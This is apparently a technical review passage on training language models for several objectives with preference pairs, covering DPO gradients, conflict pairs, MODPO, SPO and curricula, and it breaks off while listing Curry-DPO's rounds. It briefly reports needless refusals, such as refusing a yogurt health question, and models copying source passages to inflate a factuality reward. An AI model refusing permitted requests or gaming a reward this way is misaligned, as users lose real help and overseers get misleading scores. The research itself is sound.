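# Choosing, weighting and ordering preference pairs when a language model is trained for several objectives

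## Preference pairs, direct preference optimisation and conflicting objectives

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one of them. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, then usually tune it so that its answers suit its users. Much of this tuning relies on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The label can come from a human annotator, another language model or a simple rule.

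Developers usually want a model's answers to be both helpful and harmless, and often truthful and concise as well. The response that is better on one of these objectives may be worse on another. Some researchers have dealt with this conflict by changing the loss, the formula that training minimises. Others decide which preference pairs to keep, how much each pair should count, and in what order to present them.

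### One prompt and three responses

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, give an example with three responses to a prompt about whether people should be allowed to marry their siblings. Each response has one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Such scores typically come from reward models, each of which scores responses on one objective.

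| Response | Content | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A "no", with genetic and legal reasons | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | A remark that some cultures practised sibling marriage, with advice to marry outside the family | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | A bare "no", without reasons | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A pair is consistent if the chosen response scores higher on every objective considered. Response A beats B by 0.1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the pair A–B is consistent when A is chosen. B–C is a conflict pair, since B leads by 0.1 on helpfulness but trails by 0.2 on harmlessness. A–C is a milder conflict pair, since A leads by 0.2 on helpfulness and trails by only 0.1 on harmlessness. These differences are the score gaps of each pair, and a rule that uses only their signs treats A–C and B–C alike. Xu and colleagues use such a rule, which they call reward consistency. It keeps A–B and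 discards both conflict pairs.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

The established way of learning from preference pairs was to fit a reward model to the labels and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high scores. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

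Both procedures start from the same goal: a high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a fixed copy of the language model, usually as it stood before this stage of training, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best model under this goal has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response $y$ by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $x$ the prompt, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

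$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling constant.

DPO combines this with a standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. In that model the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two language models supply:

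$$m = \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward margin $m$ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response $y_w$ than that of the rejected response $y_l$. The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, and training minimises its average over the dataset.

The gradient of this loss shows what a single pair does to the model. The reference model is fixed, so its terms drop out, and a step of gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to

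$$\underbrace{\beta\,(1 - \sigma(\beta m))}_{\text{weight}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}.$$

The direction of the update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight is a positive number that scales the update.

Before the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the factor $1-\sigma(\beta m)$ equals 1/2 for every pair, as Liu and Yan (2026) point out in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*. The factor then shrinks on pairs that the model has learned. In an ordinary DPO run on the HelpSteer2 dataset with β = 0.1, Liu and Yan recorded a value of 0.946 for $\sigma(\beta m)$ later in training. At that value the factor is 0.054, about a ninth of its initial value, and the margin is $\ln(0.946/0.054)/0.1$, or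 roughly 28.6. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, a relative shift of a tenth per token over some 300 tokens is enough to produce a margin of this size. For a pair with a margin of −28.6, on which the model has moved the wrong way, the factor would be 0.946.

The loss contains only the label, the two probabilities and the reference model, so it doesn't distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness. At the start of training, a conflict pair has the same weight factor as a consistent one. For the pair A–C, a label that follows helpfulness produces a step that raises A and lowers C, while a label that follows harmlessness produces a step of the same size in the opposite direction. If a dataset held both labels for this pair, the two steps would cancel exactly at the start, and the combined loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so the model would learn nothing from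 the pair. But in most datasets each pair has only one label, so the steps don't cancel. A helpfulness label on B–C trains the model towards the less harmless response, and this can affect other prompts too, because all prompts share the same parameters.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to combine the scores for each objective into one number. A developer picks non-negative weights that sum to one, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the responses above score 0.75 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.70 for C, so A wins both its pairs and C beats B. A beats B whatever the weights are, but A beats C only if helpfulness carries more than a third of the weight, and B beats C only if it carries more than two thirds.

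A consistent pair's label stays the same under every choice of weights, so a developer can train on it without deciding how much harmlessness matters relative to helpfulness. The label on a conflict pair reflects a decision someone has already made about that trade-off, intentionally or not.

Response A also dominates B, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. No response dominates A or C. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates, and moving from one point on the front to another always lowers the score on at least one objective. The same definitions apply in multi-objective training, where the options are whole models and the scores are averages over many prompts.

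Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model that takes the objectives' weights as part of its prompt, so the trade-off is visible in single answers. They asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

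A weighted sum cannot reach every point of a Pareto front. Suppose a fourth response scored 0.48 on helpfulness and 0.94 on harmlessness. None of the other three dominates it, so it belongs on the front. But it lies just below the straight line between A and C, so either A or C has a higher sum whatever the weights. At the weights where A and C tie, both score 0.80 and the fourth response scores 0.787. Lee and colleagues note that this limit also applies to models. It disappears if one can mix models freely, which they call an idealisation. They also cite a 1997 result by Das and Dennis that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points on the front. Equal weights are therefore a convention and may not produce a balanced model.

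### Training for all objectives at once or one after another

Training for several objectives can be simultaneous or sequential. Simultaneous training puts the preference pairs for all objectives into one dataset. Sequential training takes one objective at a time, and the model from each round usually serves as the reference model for the next.

Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model in both ways with ordinary DPO and unaltered data. They measured a harmless rate and a win rate. The harmless rate is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge model labels safe. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the starting model that the trained model wins, according to another judge.

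| Training | Harmless rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Harmlessness pairs only | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Harmlessness pairs, then helpfulness pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Both kinds of pair at once | 56.15% | 71.05% |

In the sequential run, the second round of training, on helpfulness, undid most of the harmlessness gained in the first. Training on mixed pairs gave nearly the same result, within about a percentage point on both measures, so in this experiment the loss of harmlessness did not depend on whether helpfulness was trained later or at the same time. These figures describe only what these pairs produced and do not establish a general rate of exchange between the objectives. Neither the harmlessness-only model nor the mixed one dominates the other, but both may lie well below the front that the same base model could reach with different data.

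### Selecting, weighting and scheduling pairs

There are three things one can do to a pair without touching its text: select it, weight it or schedule it. The gradient makes the relation between them precise. Give each pair $i$ a multiplier $a_i$, so that its contribution to a step becomes

$$a_i \cdot \beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta m_i)) \cdot \text{direction}_i.$$

Selection sets $a_i$ to one or zero. Hard filtering, its crudest form, sets $a_i$ to zero for every conflict pair. Building new pairs usually involves selection too, since developers sample many more responses from a model and then select among the possible pairs. Weighting allows any non-negative $a_i$, so a conflict pair can, for example, count a third as much as a consistent one.

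Scheduling changes the step at which a pair enters training, but not its multiplier. A rule that fixes the order of pairs, usually from easy to hard, is called a curriculum. Order matters because a pair's margin and gradient direction both depend on the model's current parameters. A pair that arrives after many similar ones may already have a large margin and therefore a small weight, whereas the same pair would have had a weight of 1/2 if it had come first.

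Much of the work on preference data uses these operations for reasons unrelated to conflicts. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys methods that keep pairs with a clear difference in quality, look for pairs on which the model is uncertain, or reduce the weight of responses that the current model would hardly ever produce. None of these criteria identifies conflict pairs. One response in a pair can be clearly more helpful while the other is just as clearly more harmless.

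Song also divides the making of preference data into three stages: obtaining responses, having people or software evaluate them, and turning the evaluations into a training signal such as a pair. Whether a pair is in conflict depends on the first two stages, before any loss is applied.

### The datasets and their scores

A handful of public datasets supply most of the pairs in this literature, and they differ in how their scores came about.

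UltraFeedback, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023, contains responses from a range of language models. GPT-4 rated each response on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset also includes an overall judgement, but no rating for harmlessness. The helpfulness pairs in the experiment above came from UltraFeedback.

For HelpSteer2, by Zhilin Wang and colleagues (2024), human annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Harmlessness is again missing, so researchers who want to measure it in HelpSteer2 responses need their own scorer.

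PKU-SafeRLHF comes from Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University (2024). Each pair has separate labels for the more helpful response and the more harmless one, and the responses also have safety labels. Xu and colleagues took their harmlessness pairs from this dataset.

A fourth dataset, HH-RLHF, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), has separate sets of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators judged each pair on only one of the two, so measuring conflict within a pair again requires an additional scorer.

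### How often the objectives disagree

Several groups have counted conflicts in these datasets. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted them in UltraFeedback by comparing the ratings on single aspects with the overall preference. The table shows their figure and four others.

| Responses | What the count compares | Source of the scores | Result | Counted by |
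|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 pairs | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Reward models | 60% not consistent | Xu and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 pairs | Helpfulness and brevity | Human ratings; response length | 57% in conflict | Liu and Yan |
| UltraFeedback pairs | Single aspects and overall preference | Annotations in the dataset | Nearly 30% in conflict | Zhang and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF pairs | Helpfulness and safety | Helpfulness label; separate safety score | 2.5% in conflict | Liu and Yan |
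| New responses to HH-RLHF prompts | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Two reward models | 26% agreement, so about 74% in conflict | Lee and colleagues |

The rates vary enormously, partly because the definitions differ. Xu and colleagues require the chosen response to score strictly higher on every objective, so a pair with a tie on harmlessness fails their test. Liu and Yan count a tie as a match. Ties are rare with continuous reward-model scores but common with a five-point scale or a yes-or-no safety label, where the two definitions can give quite different rates for the same data.

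It is also not entirely clear which scorers produced the 60% figure, because Xu and colleagues do not name them where they report it. In the accompanying selection experiment, they scored harmlessness with a model they had trained with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The conflict rate also depends on which direction of a criterion the developer prefers. The 57% for HelpSteer2 is the share of pairs in which the response with the higher helpfulness rating is also the longer one, so it is a conflict rate only for a developer who wants short answers. The same annotations would give a rate of at most 43% for a developer who wants long ones.

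The conflict rate can be high even when objectives are unrelated. Two unrelated objectives would order half of all pairs differently by chance. With three such objectives, three quarters of the pairs would contain some conflict, and with four, seven eighths would. A rate of 57% or 60% for two objectives is therefore close to the 50% expected from independent scores. The 74% on HH-RLHF is well above that, which suggests that the two scores tend to favour opposite responses.

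Lee and colleagues give the most systematic figures on this point. They generated responses with a Llama 2 model not yet optimised for any of the objectives and measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. They also computed the rank correlation between the scores, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Prompts | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
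|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Summary quality (second scorer) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

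BeaverTails is a dataset of mostly harmful prompts, and Reddit TL;DR is a summarisation task. On the summaries, the scorers still disagree about more than half of the pairs. But when Lee and colleagues trained on the last pair of objectives in the table, their model gave nearly the same answers whatever weights it received. Separate models trained for each set of weights also differed only slightly, so there was hardly any trade-off between the objectives. A dataset can therefore contain many conflict pairs even when its objectives are close to independent, in which case a model may well improve on both.

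The low agreement on HH-RLHF may partly reflect a flaw in the harmlessness reward model, which Lee and colleagues found gives high scores to needless refusals. Models that they trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness scorer, not used in training, penalised such refusals. Some of the measured conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore be a conflict between helpfulness and refusing, though it is hard to say how much. The flaw probably does not account for the whole disagreement, because the BeaverTails figure is practically the same and refusal is often the right answer there.

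Researchers also disagree about what a conflict indicates. Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflicts in their setting mainly to poor data quality rather than incompatibility between the aspects. That is plausible for truthfulness and overall quality, and if it is right, removing the conflicting pairs does little harm. It is much less plausible for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a response that fully answers a dangerous question can be both more helpful and more harmful than the alternative, and both labels are then correct. None of the rates above distinguishes data errors from real trade-offs or accounts for the size of the score gaps.

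PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails show how much the choice of responses and scorers can change the measured conflict rate. Both datasets come from the group at Peking University and concern helpfulness and harm. Liu and Yan find a conflict in one in forty PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, using the dataset's helpfulness label and a safety score. Lee and colleagues find a conflict in about three in four pairs, using BeaverTails prompts, new responses from a single model and two small reward models. The two results are compatible because the prompts, responses and scorers all differ. A conflict rate depends on both the dataset and the scorers, and it can change again if an algorithm picks which pairs to send for labelling. Which pairs conflict also depends on the scorers. Hard filtering of HelpSteer2 for either harmlessness or brevity would remove more than half of the dataset, but there is no reason to expect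 that both filters would remove the same pairs.

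## Weighting pairs inside a multi-objective loss (2023 to 2024)

The first extensions of DPO to several objectives kept every conflict pair and built the additional objectives into the loss. Until then, developers usually took a fixed weighted sum of several reward models' scores and ran reinforcement learning on it. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rewarded soups* that serving many different users this way takes many training runs, because each set of weights needs its own run and a small change in the weights can change the best model considerably. They proposed training one model per reward and averaging the models' parameters. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which keeps the weighted sum but drops the reinforcement learning.

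When the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, MODPO first fits a reward model to the harmlessness labels. It then trains the language model on the helpfulness pairs alone, with a loss that also includes the reward model's harmlessness scores for both responses in each pair.

### Deriving the two-objective loss

Let $r_1$ be the reward for the objective that the labels follow (here helpfulness) and $r_2$ the reward for the second objective (harmlessness), with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that sum to one. The goal is a high expected value of $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, minus the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model. This is the goal behind ordinary DPO with a different reward, so the best model has the same form as before:

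$$w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The labels depend only on $r_1$, so the next step is to solve for it:

$$r_1(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w_1} \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\, r_2(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{w_1} \log Z(x).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the label is $\sigma(r_1(x,y_w) - r_1(x,y_l))$. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference, as it does in DPO. Write $m$ for the implicit reward margin and $\Delta_2 = r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)$ for the score gap on the second objective. The loss for one pair is then

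$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta m - w_2 \Delta_2}{w_1}\right).$$

Both responses and the harmlessness reward model are fixed, so $w_2\Delta_2/w_1$ is a constant that one can compute for each pair before training. The change adds two lines of code to DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a general form for such losses, which subtracts a target margin inside the sigmoid σ. In MODPO, the second objective sets the target margin separately for each pair.

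A step of gradient descent on this loss changes the parameters in proportion to

$$\frac{\beta}{w_1}\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_2 \Delta_2 - \beta m}{w_1}\right) \cdot \big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The bracket on the right is the same as in ordinary DPO. The constant has zero gradient and appears only inside the weight factor, which is always positive. A pair's second score therefore changes the size of the update, but the update always favours the response labelled as chosen. The same holds for any offset inside the sigmoid that doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Xu and colleagues later based a proof about conflict pairs on this gradient.

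### The weight factor at the start of training

Before the first step, $m$ is zero, so the weight factor is $\sigma(w_2\Delta_2/w_1)$. The table gives its value for three score gaps and three weight settings, with the weight of the labelled objective first.

| Second-objective score gap | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (consistent pair) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.9999 |
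| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 (conflict pair) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.0001 |

With equal weights, the consistent pair counts 2.7 times as much as the conflict pair. With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for the other objective, it counts only 1.12 times as much, and MODPO is close to ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels. With those weights reversed, the conflict pair counts for almost nothing, which is close to hard filtering, at least at the start of training.

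These figures depend on the scale of the second score as much as on the weights. At 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 9 would bring the factor back to 0.73, so a reward model with scores nine times as large would undo the change in weights. Small gaps have little effect even under equal weights, because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than a quarter. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives this slope as $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$ in its derivation of the DPO gradient. For the three responses about sibling marriage, whose scores lie between 0 and 1, equal weights and helpfulness labels give a factor of 0.525 for the consistent pair A–B, 0.475 for A–C and 0.45 for B–C. Unlike a rule that uses only signs, MODPO gives the milder conflict a larger factor than the sharper one, but on this scale all three factors are nearly the same.

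The leading factor $\beta/w_1$ is the same for all pairs. It is 1.1β when the labelled objective has a weight of 0.9 and 10β when the weight is 0.1, so changing the weights also changes the overall size of the updates. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes a similar coupling for β itself, which multiplies the gradient in several variants of DPO. Optimisers that rescale gradients by their recent size, such as Adam, remove much of a common factor like this but don't change the ratio between pairs.

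### How an offset can steer the model

The offset can train a model for a second objective even though it never changes the direction of an update. Zhou and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which the labels are random, so they favour neither response, and the reward of interest is put into the offset with a weight of one. They conclude that this reward alone steers the model.

Suppose a pair of responses appears twice, once with each label, and the first response scores higher by 1. The factor starts at 0.73 when the first response is labelled as preferred and at 0.27 when the second is. The two updates point in opposite directions, leaving a net push of 0.46 towards the first response. This push shrinks as the margin grows and reaches zero when $\beta m$ equals the score gap of 1. At that point the model has learned the reward difference exactly, even though each update pushed towards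 the response labelled as preferred.

Zhou and colleagues show that MODPO has the same ideal solution as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, but their argument assumes that each pair has labels in both directions, in the proportions given by the Bradley–Terry model. A typical dataset has one label per pair, and the loss on such a pair has no minimum at any finite margin. Training therefore keeps widening the margin in favour of the chosen response, though more slowly if the pair is in conflict. With equal weights and β = 0.1, two pairs with gaps of +1 and −1 have the same weight factor once the margin of the conflict pair is 10 lower. The offset therefore holds back a conflict pair's margin by a fixed amount but doesn't stop it from growing. Opposite labels on similar pairs can still partly balance each other.

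### The MODPO experiments

For the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 examples from BeaverTails and started from a reproduction of the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. They trained a model with DPO on the harmlessness pairs and used its log-probability ratio to the reference model as the harmlessness reward, instead of a separate scorer. They also used this model as the end point with all the weight on harmlessness, where the MODPO loss would divide by zero.

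They compared the resulting models with three main alternatives: reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, averaging the parameters of two DPO models, and ordinary DPO on both datasets, multiplying each dataset's loss by its objective's weight. The last method also weights pairs, but it gives every pair in a dataset the same multiplier, whether or not the objectives conflict on that pair.

In a controlled version of the experiment, two existing reward models relabelled the pairs and also judged the results. MODPO's front was at least as good as reinforcement learning's and better than those of the two DPO alternatives. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a model can become harmless just by refusing requests, which is easy to learn through reinforcement learning. With the original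 human labels and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, MODPO again had the better front.

A second set of experiments used long answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The labels recorded overall preference, and published reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness supplied the second score. MODPO again beat reinforcement learning at a similar distance from the reference model. Some models trained with a heavy weight on factuality or completeness learned to copy passages from the source, which raises the reward score without improving the answers much.

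MODPO used less than a third of the GPU time that reinforcement learning did. Training one safety model took 4.0 hours rather than 13.8, and training one for the long answers took 9.4 rather than 34.0. MODPO still needed a separate model for each set of weights. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticised this in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* and trained a single model that takes the weights as part of its prompt. They also cited earlier experiments in which MODPO was of limited use for aligning different objectives.

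### Sequential preference optimisation

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, applied a similar offset to sequential training. Their method, SPO, begins with ordinary DPO on the first objective. The second round maximises the reward for the new objective under two constraints: the model must stay near the first-round model, and its reward on the first objective must not fall below a threshold. In the solution, a number α stands in for the threshold and sets how much the first objective counts. The loss for a pair in the second round is

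$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, m_{\text{new}} - \alpha\beta\, m_{\text{old}}\big).$$

Here $m_{\text{new}}$ is the margin of the model being trained relative to the first-round model, and $m_{\text{old}}$ is the margin of the first-round model relative to the starting model. Since $m_{\text{old}}$ is fixed by then, it has the same role as the score gap in MODPO. If the first-round model has come to favour the response now labelled as chosen, $m_{\text{old}}$ is positive and the pair counts for more, while if it favours the other response, the pair counts for less. Later rounds have one such term for each earlier round, with slightly smaller coefficients for older rounds (0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 for α = 0.1).

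Lou and colleagues set both α and β to 0.1, so the weight factor at the start of the second round is $\sigma(0.01\, m_{\text{old}})$. A first-round margin of 28.6, the size derived from Liu and Yan's DPO run, gives a factor of 0.57 for a consistent pair and 0.43 for a conflict pair. A margin of 100 gives 0.73 for a consistent pair and 0.27 for a conflict pair.

They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 26,900 pairs from an early version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They also made a harder version of the dataset by adding refusals, which are harmless but unhelpful. They used GPT-4 to compare SPO's answers with those of ordinary sequential DPO, the same procedure with α = 0. The table gives SPO's win rate on two sets of prompts for helpfulness and two for harmlessness.

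| Training data and first objective | Model | HH-RLHF, helpful | AlpacaEval, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With refusals, helpfulness first | 7B | 81.5% | 78.0% | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| With refusals, helpfulness first | 13B | 81.5% | 81.5% | 57.5% | 54.3% |
| Original, harmlessness first | 7B | 53.1% | 56.3% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

In each row SPO has its largest advantage on the objective trained first, which the offset is meant to protect. The 7B model trained with refusals lost some harmlessness in exchange. The 13B model did not, but Lou and colleagues explain that the model it was compared with had collapsed into extremely simple, harmless answers, and the judge also scored language quality and understanding of the request. Raising α from 0 to 0.7 increased the helpfulness reward and lowered the harmlessness reward, so α mostly selects a point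 on the trade-off between them.

Sequential DPO looks like an unusually weak baseline in the experiments with refusals. On the helpful HH-RLHF prompts, the 7B SPO model beat sequential DPO in 81.5% of comparisons but beat a model trained only for harmlessness in 64.6%. This suggests that sequential DPO ended up less helpful than a model that had never trained on helpfulness pairs. In a separate test with 200 safe questions, sequential DPO refused between 30.5% and 62.5% of them over five rounds through the harmlessness data, while SPO refused none. Factors of 0.57 and 0.43 could hardly produce such a difference. The first-round margins on refusal pairs were probably much larger. A margin of −300 would give a starting factor of 0.05.

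Lou and colleagues also tested four objectives that did not conflict. Each rewarded the presence of one special token, so an ideal answer could contain all four. After four rounds, 50.3% of SPO's answers contained all four tokens. None of sequential DPO's answers did, and only the last token appeared reliably. The offset evidently reduces forgetting, which can happen even when objectives do not conflict. The gain was smaller on four of HelpSteer2's human-rated attributes. SPO won 55% to 58% of comparisons with sequential DPO on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 49.4% on verbosity, the last attribute trained.

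### What the two losses assume

Both losses assume that the objectives combine linearly. Zhou and colleagues list this among their limitations and accept that real preferences may not. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* rejects the assumption for helpfulness and harmlessness, which it describes as having no natural way to be combined into one number. Its method maximises a primary objective and sets lower bounds on the others. SPO also starts from a lower bound, but fixing α turns it into a weighted sum, which doesn't guarantee that the model meets the bound. Lou and colleagues propose adjusting α during training to keep the earlier reward near a chosen threshold.

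The scores must also be comparable. In MODPO, the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of the labelled objective, so a reward difference of 1 means that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. The second score needs the same unit if equal weights are to mean equal importance. A reward model trained on comparisons has roughly this unit, but the relevance and factuality models in the long-answer experiments do not, because they give +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, depending on whether it contains an error. Gupta and colleagues gave their rewards similar ranges by rescaling them all to roughly 0 to 1 before adding them. In MODPO, rescaling only the second score this way would keep its offset small.

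The third assumption is that the reward models are accurate. In a side experiment, Lou and colleagues trained two reward models and tested them on held-out pairs. The harmlessness model matched 71.0% of the harmlessness labels, and the helpfulness model matched 67.1% of the helpfulness labels. If MODPO used this harmlessness model for its second score, the offset would have the wrong sign on nearly three pairs in ten. A single error does limited damage because an offset cannot reverse a label. With equal weights and a true gap of 1, a wrong sign changes the factor at the start from 0.73 to 0.27. Systematic errors are worse because they accumulate. A scorer that rates needless refusals too highly, like the one Lee and colleagues found, would reduce the weight of useful answers across the whole dataset.

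### Later results with the same losses

Xu and colleagues later ran both methods on Llama 3 as baselines for their own method. The table compares the two baselines with ordinary DPO on the same unaltered data. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions.

| Training | Loss | Harmless rate | Win rate | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, UltraFeedback second | DPO | 56.53% | 72.29% | – |
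| Sequential, UltraFeedback second | SPO | 62.69% | 66.08% | – |
| Sequential, HelpSteer2 second | DPO | 71.24% | 60.24% | – |
| Sequential, HelpSteer2 second | SPO | 71.15% | 61.24% | – |
| Simultaneous, two objectives | DPO | 56.15% | 71.05% | – |
| Simultaneous, two objectives | MODPO | 69.42% | 75.03% | – |
| Simultaneous, three objectives | DPO | 53.07% | 70.06% | 57.03% |
| Simultaneous, three objectives | MODPO | 48.84% | 60.37% | 55.78% |

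On UltraFeedback, SPO gained about six points of harmlessness and lost about six of win rate, so the average stayed the same. On HelpSteer2 it made almost no difference. MODPO improved on both measures with two objectives but was worse than ordinary DPO on all three once truthfulness was added. Authors rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so the three-objective result may understate MODPO's performance. Zhou and colleagues had reported good Pareto fronts with three objectives, though on the long-answer task and with different reward models.

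### When no pair serves both objectives

Xu and colleagues attribute the limits of both methods to the data, because reweighting cannot do much if the training pairs are insufficient to resolve the conflict. To see why from the gradient, suppose that a dataset contains only helpfulness-labelled conflict pairs, each with a harmlessness gap of −1. With equal weights on the two objectives, every pair starts with a factor of 0.27, and multiplying by $\beta/w_1$ gives 0.54β, compared with 0.5β in ordinary DPO. All pairs have equal weight at the start, so MODPO begins as ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels, with steps of nearly the same size. If the gaps differ, training puts more weight on the milder conflicts, but each update still favours the less harmless response.

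In the sibling-marriage example, if the dataset contains the pair B–C but not A, training on a helpfulness label makes B more likely and C less likely. A small weight limits this change, and a weight of zero prevents it. Neither weight teaches the model to write A, which is more helpful than B or C and more harmless than B. The model might still learn to write such a response from other prompts, if some of their chosen responses combine a refusal with reasons. Reinforcement learning samples new responses during training, so it can also reward A whenever the model happens to write it. Zhou and colleagues ran MODPO, and Lou and colleagues ran SPO, using only the responses already in the dataset.

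## The first curricula for preference pairs (2024)

MODPO and SPO put additional scores into the loss. In 2024 two research groups kept the DPO loss unchanged and used scores to decide when each pair enters training. One group trained language models and the other image generators. Each ranked responses by a single measure of quality, so neither had to deal with conflicts between objectives.

### Why pairs with a large score gap might come first

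Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced curriculum learning in 2009, when they showed that a model can learn faster from examples ordered from easy to hard than from the same examples in random order. Both 2024 groups treated preference pairs with a large score gap as easy and those with a small gap as hard.

One reason is that labels on such pairs are more reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks the lower-scoring response with probability $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which is 5% for a gap of 3, 27% for a gap of 1 and 48% for a gap of 0.1. These percentages hold only if the gap is in log-odds, which a difference between ratings from 1 to 5 is not, but the error rate should fall as the gap grows on any sensible scale. The other reason is that the difference between the responses is clearer. If two responses are almost equally good, an update that makes one more likely and the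 other less likely may mostly teach the model incidental wording.

The DPO loss doesn't include the score gap, so a curriculum uses the gap to order the pairs. But the model is still trained on the pairs with the least reliable labels, and because they come last, no later training corrects the errors they introduce.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, later tested part of this reasoning. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell as the gap shrank, and about half of all UltraFeedback pairs have a gap below 1.0. The experiment shows that pairs with large gaps are better training data for DPO, but not that they should come first. They also reported better results from sorted pairs than from pairs in random order.

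### Curry-DPO

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Curry-DPO*, started from datasets with four responses to each prompt. Ordinary DPO typically uses one pair per prompt. Curry-DPO ranks the four responses from best to worst and forms three pairs, always with the best response as the chosen one. Training then runs in three rounds:

1. The best response against the fourth, with the ordinary fine-tuned model as the reference model.
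2. The best against the third, with the model from round 1 as the reference model.
3. The best against the second, with the model from round 2 as the reference model.

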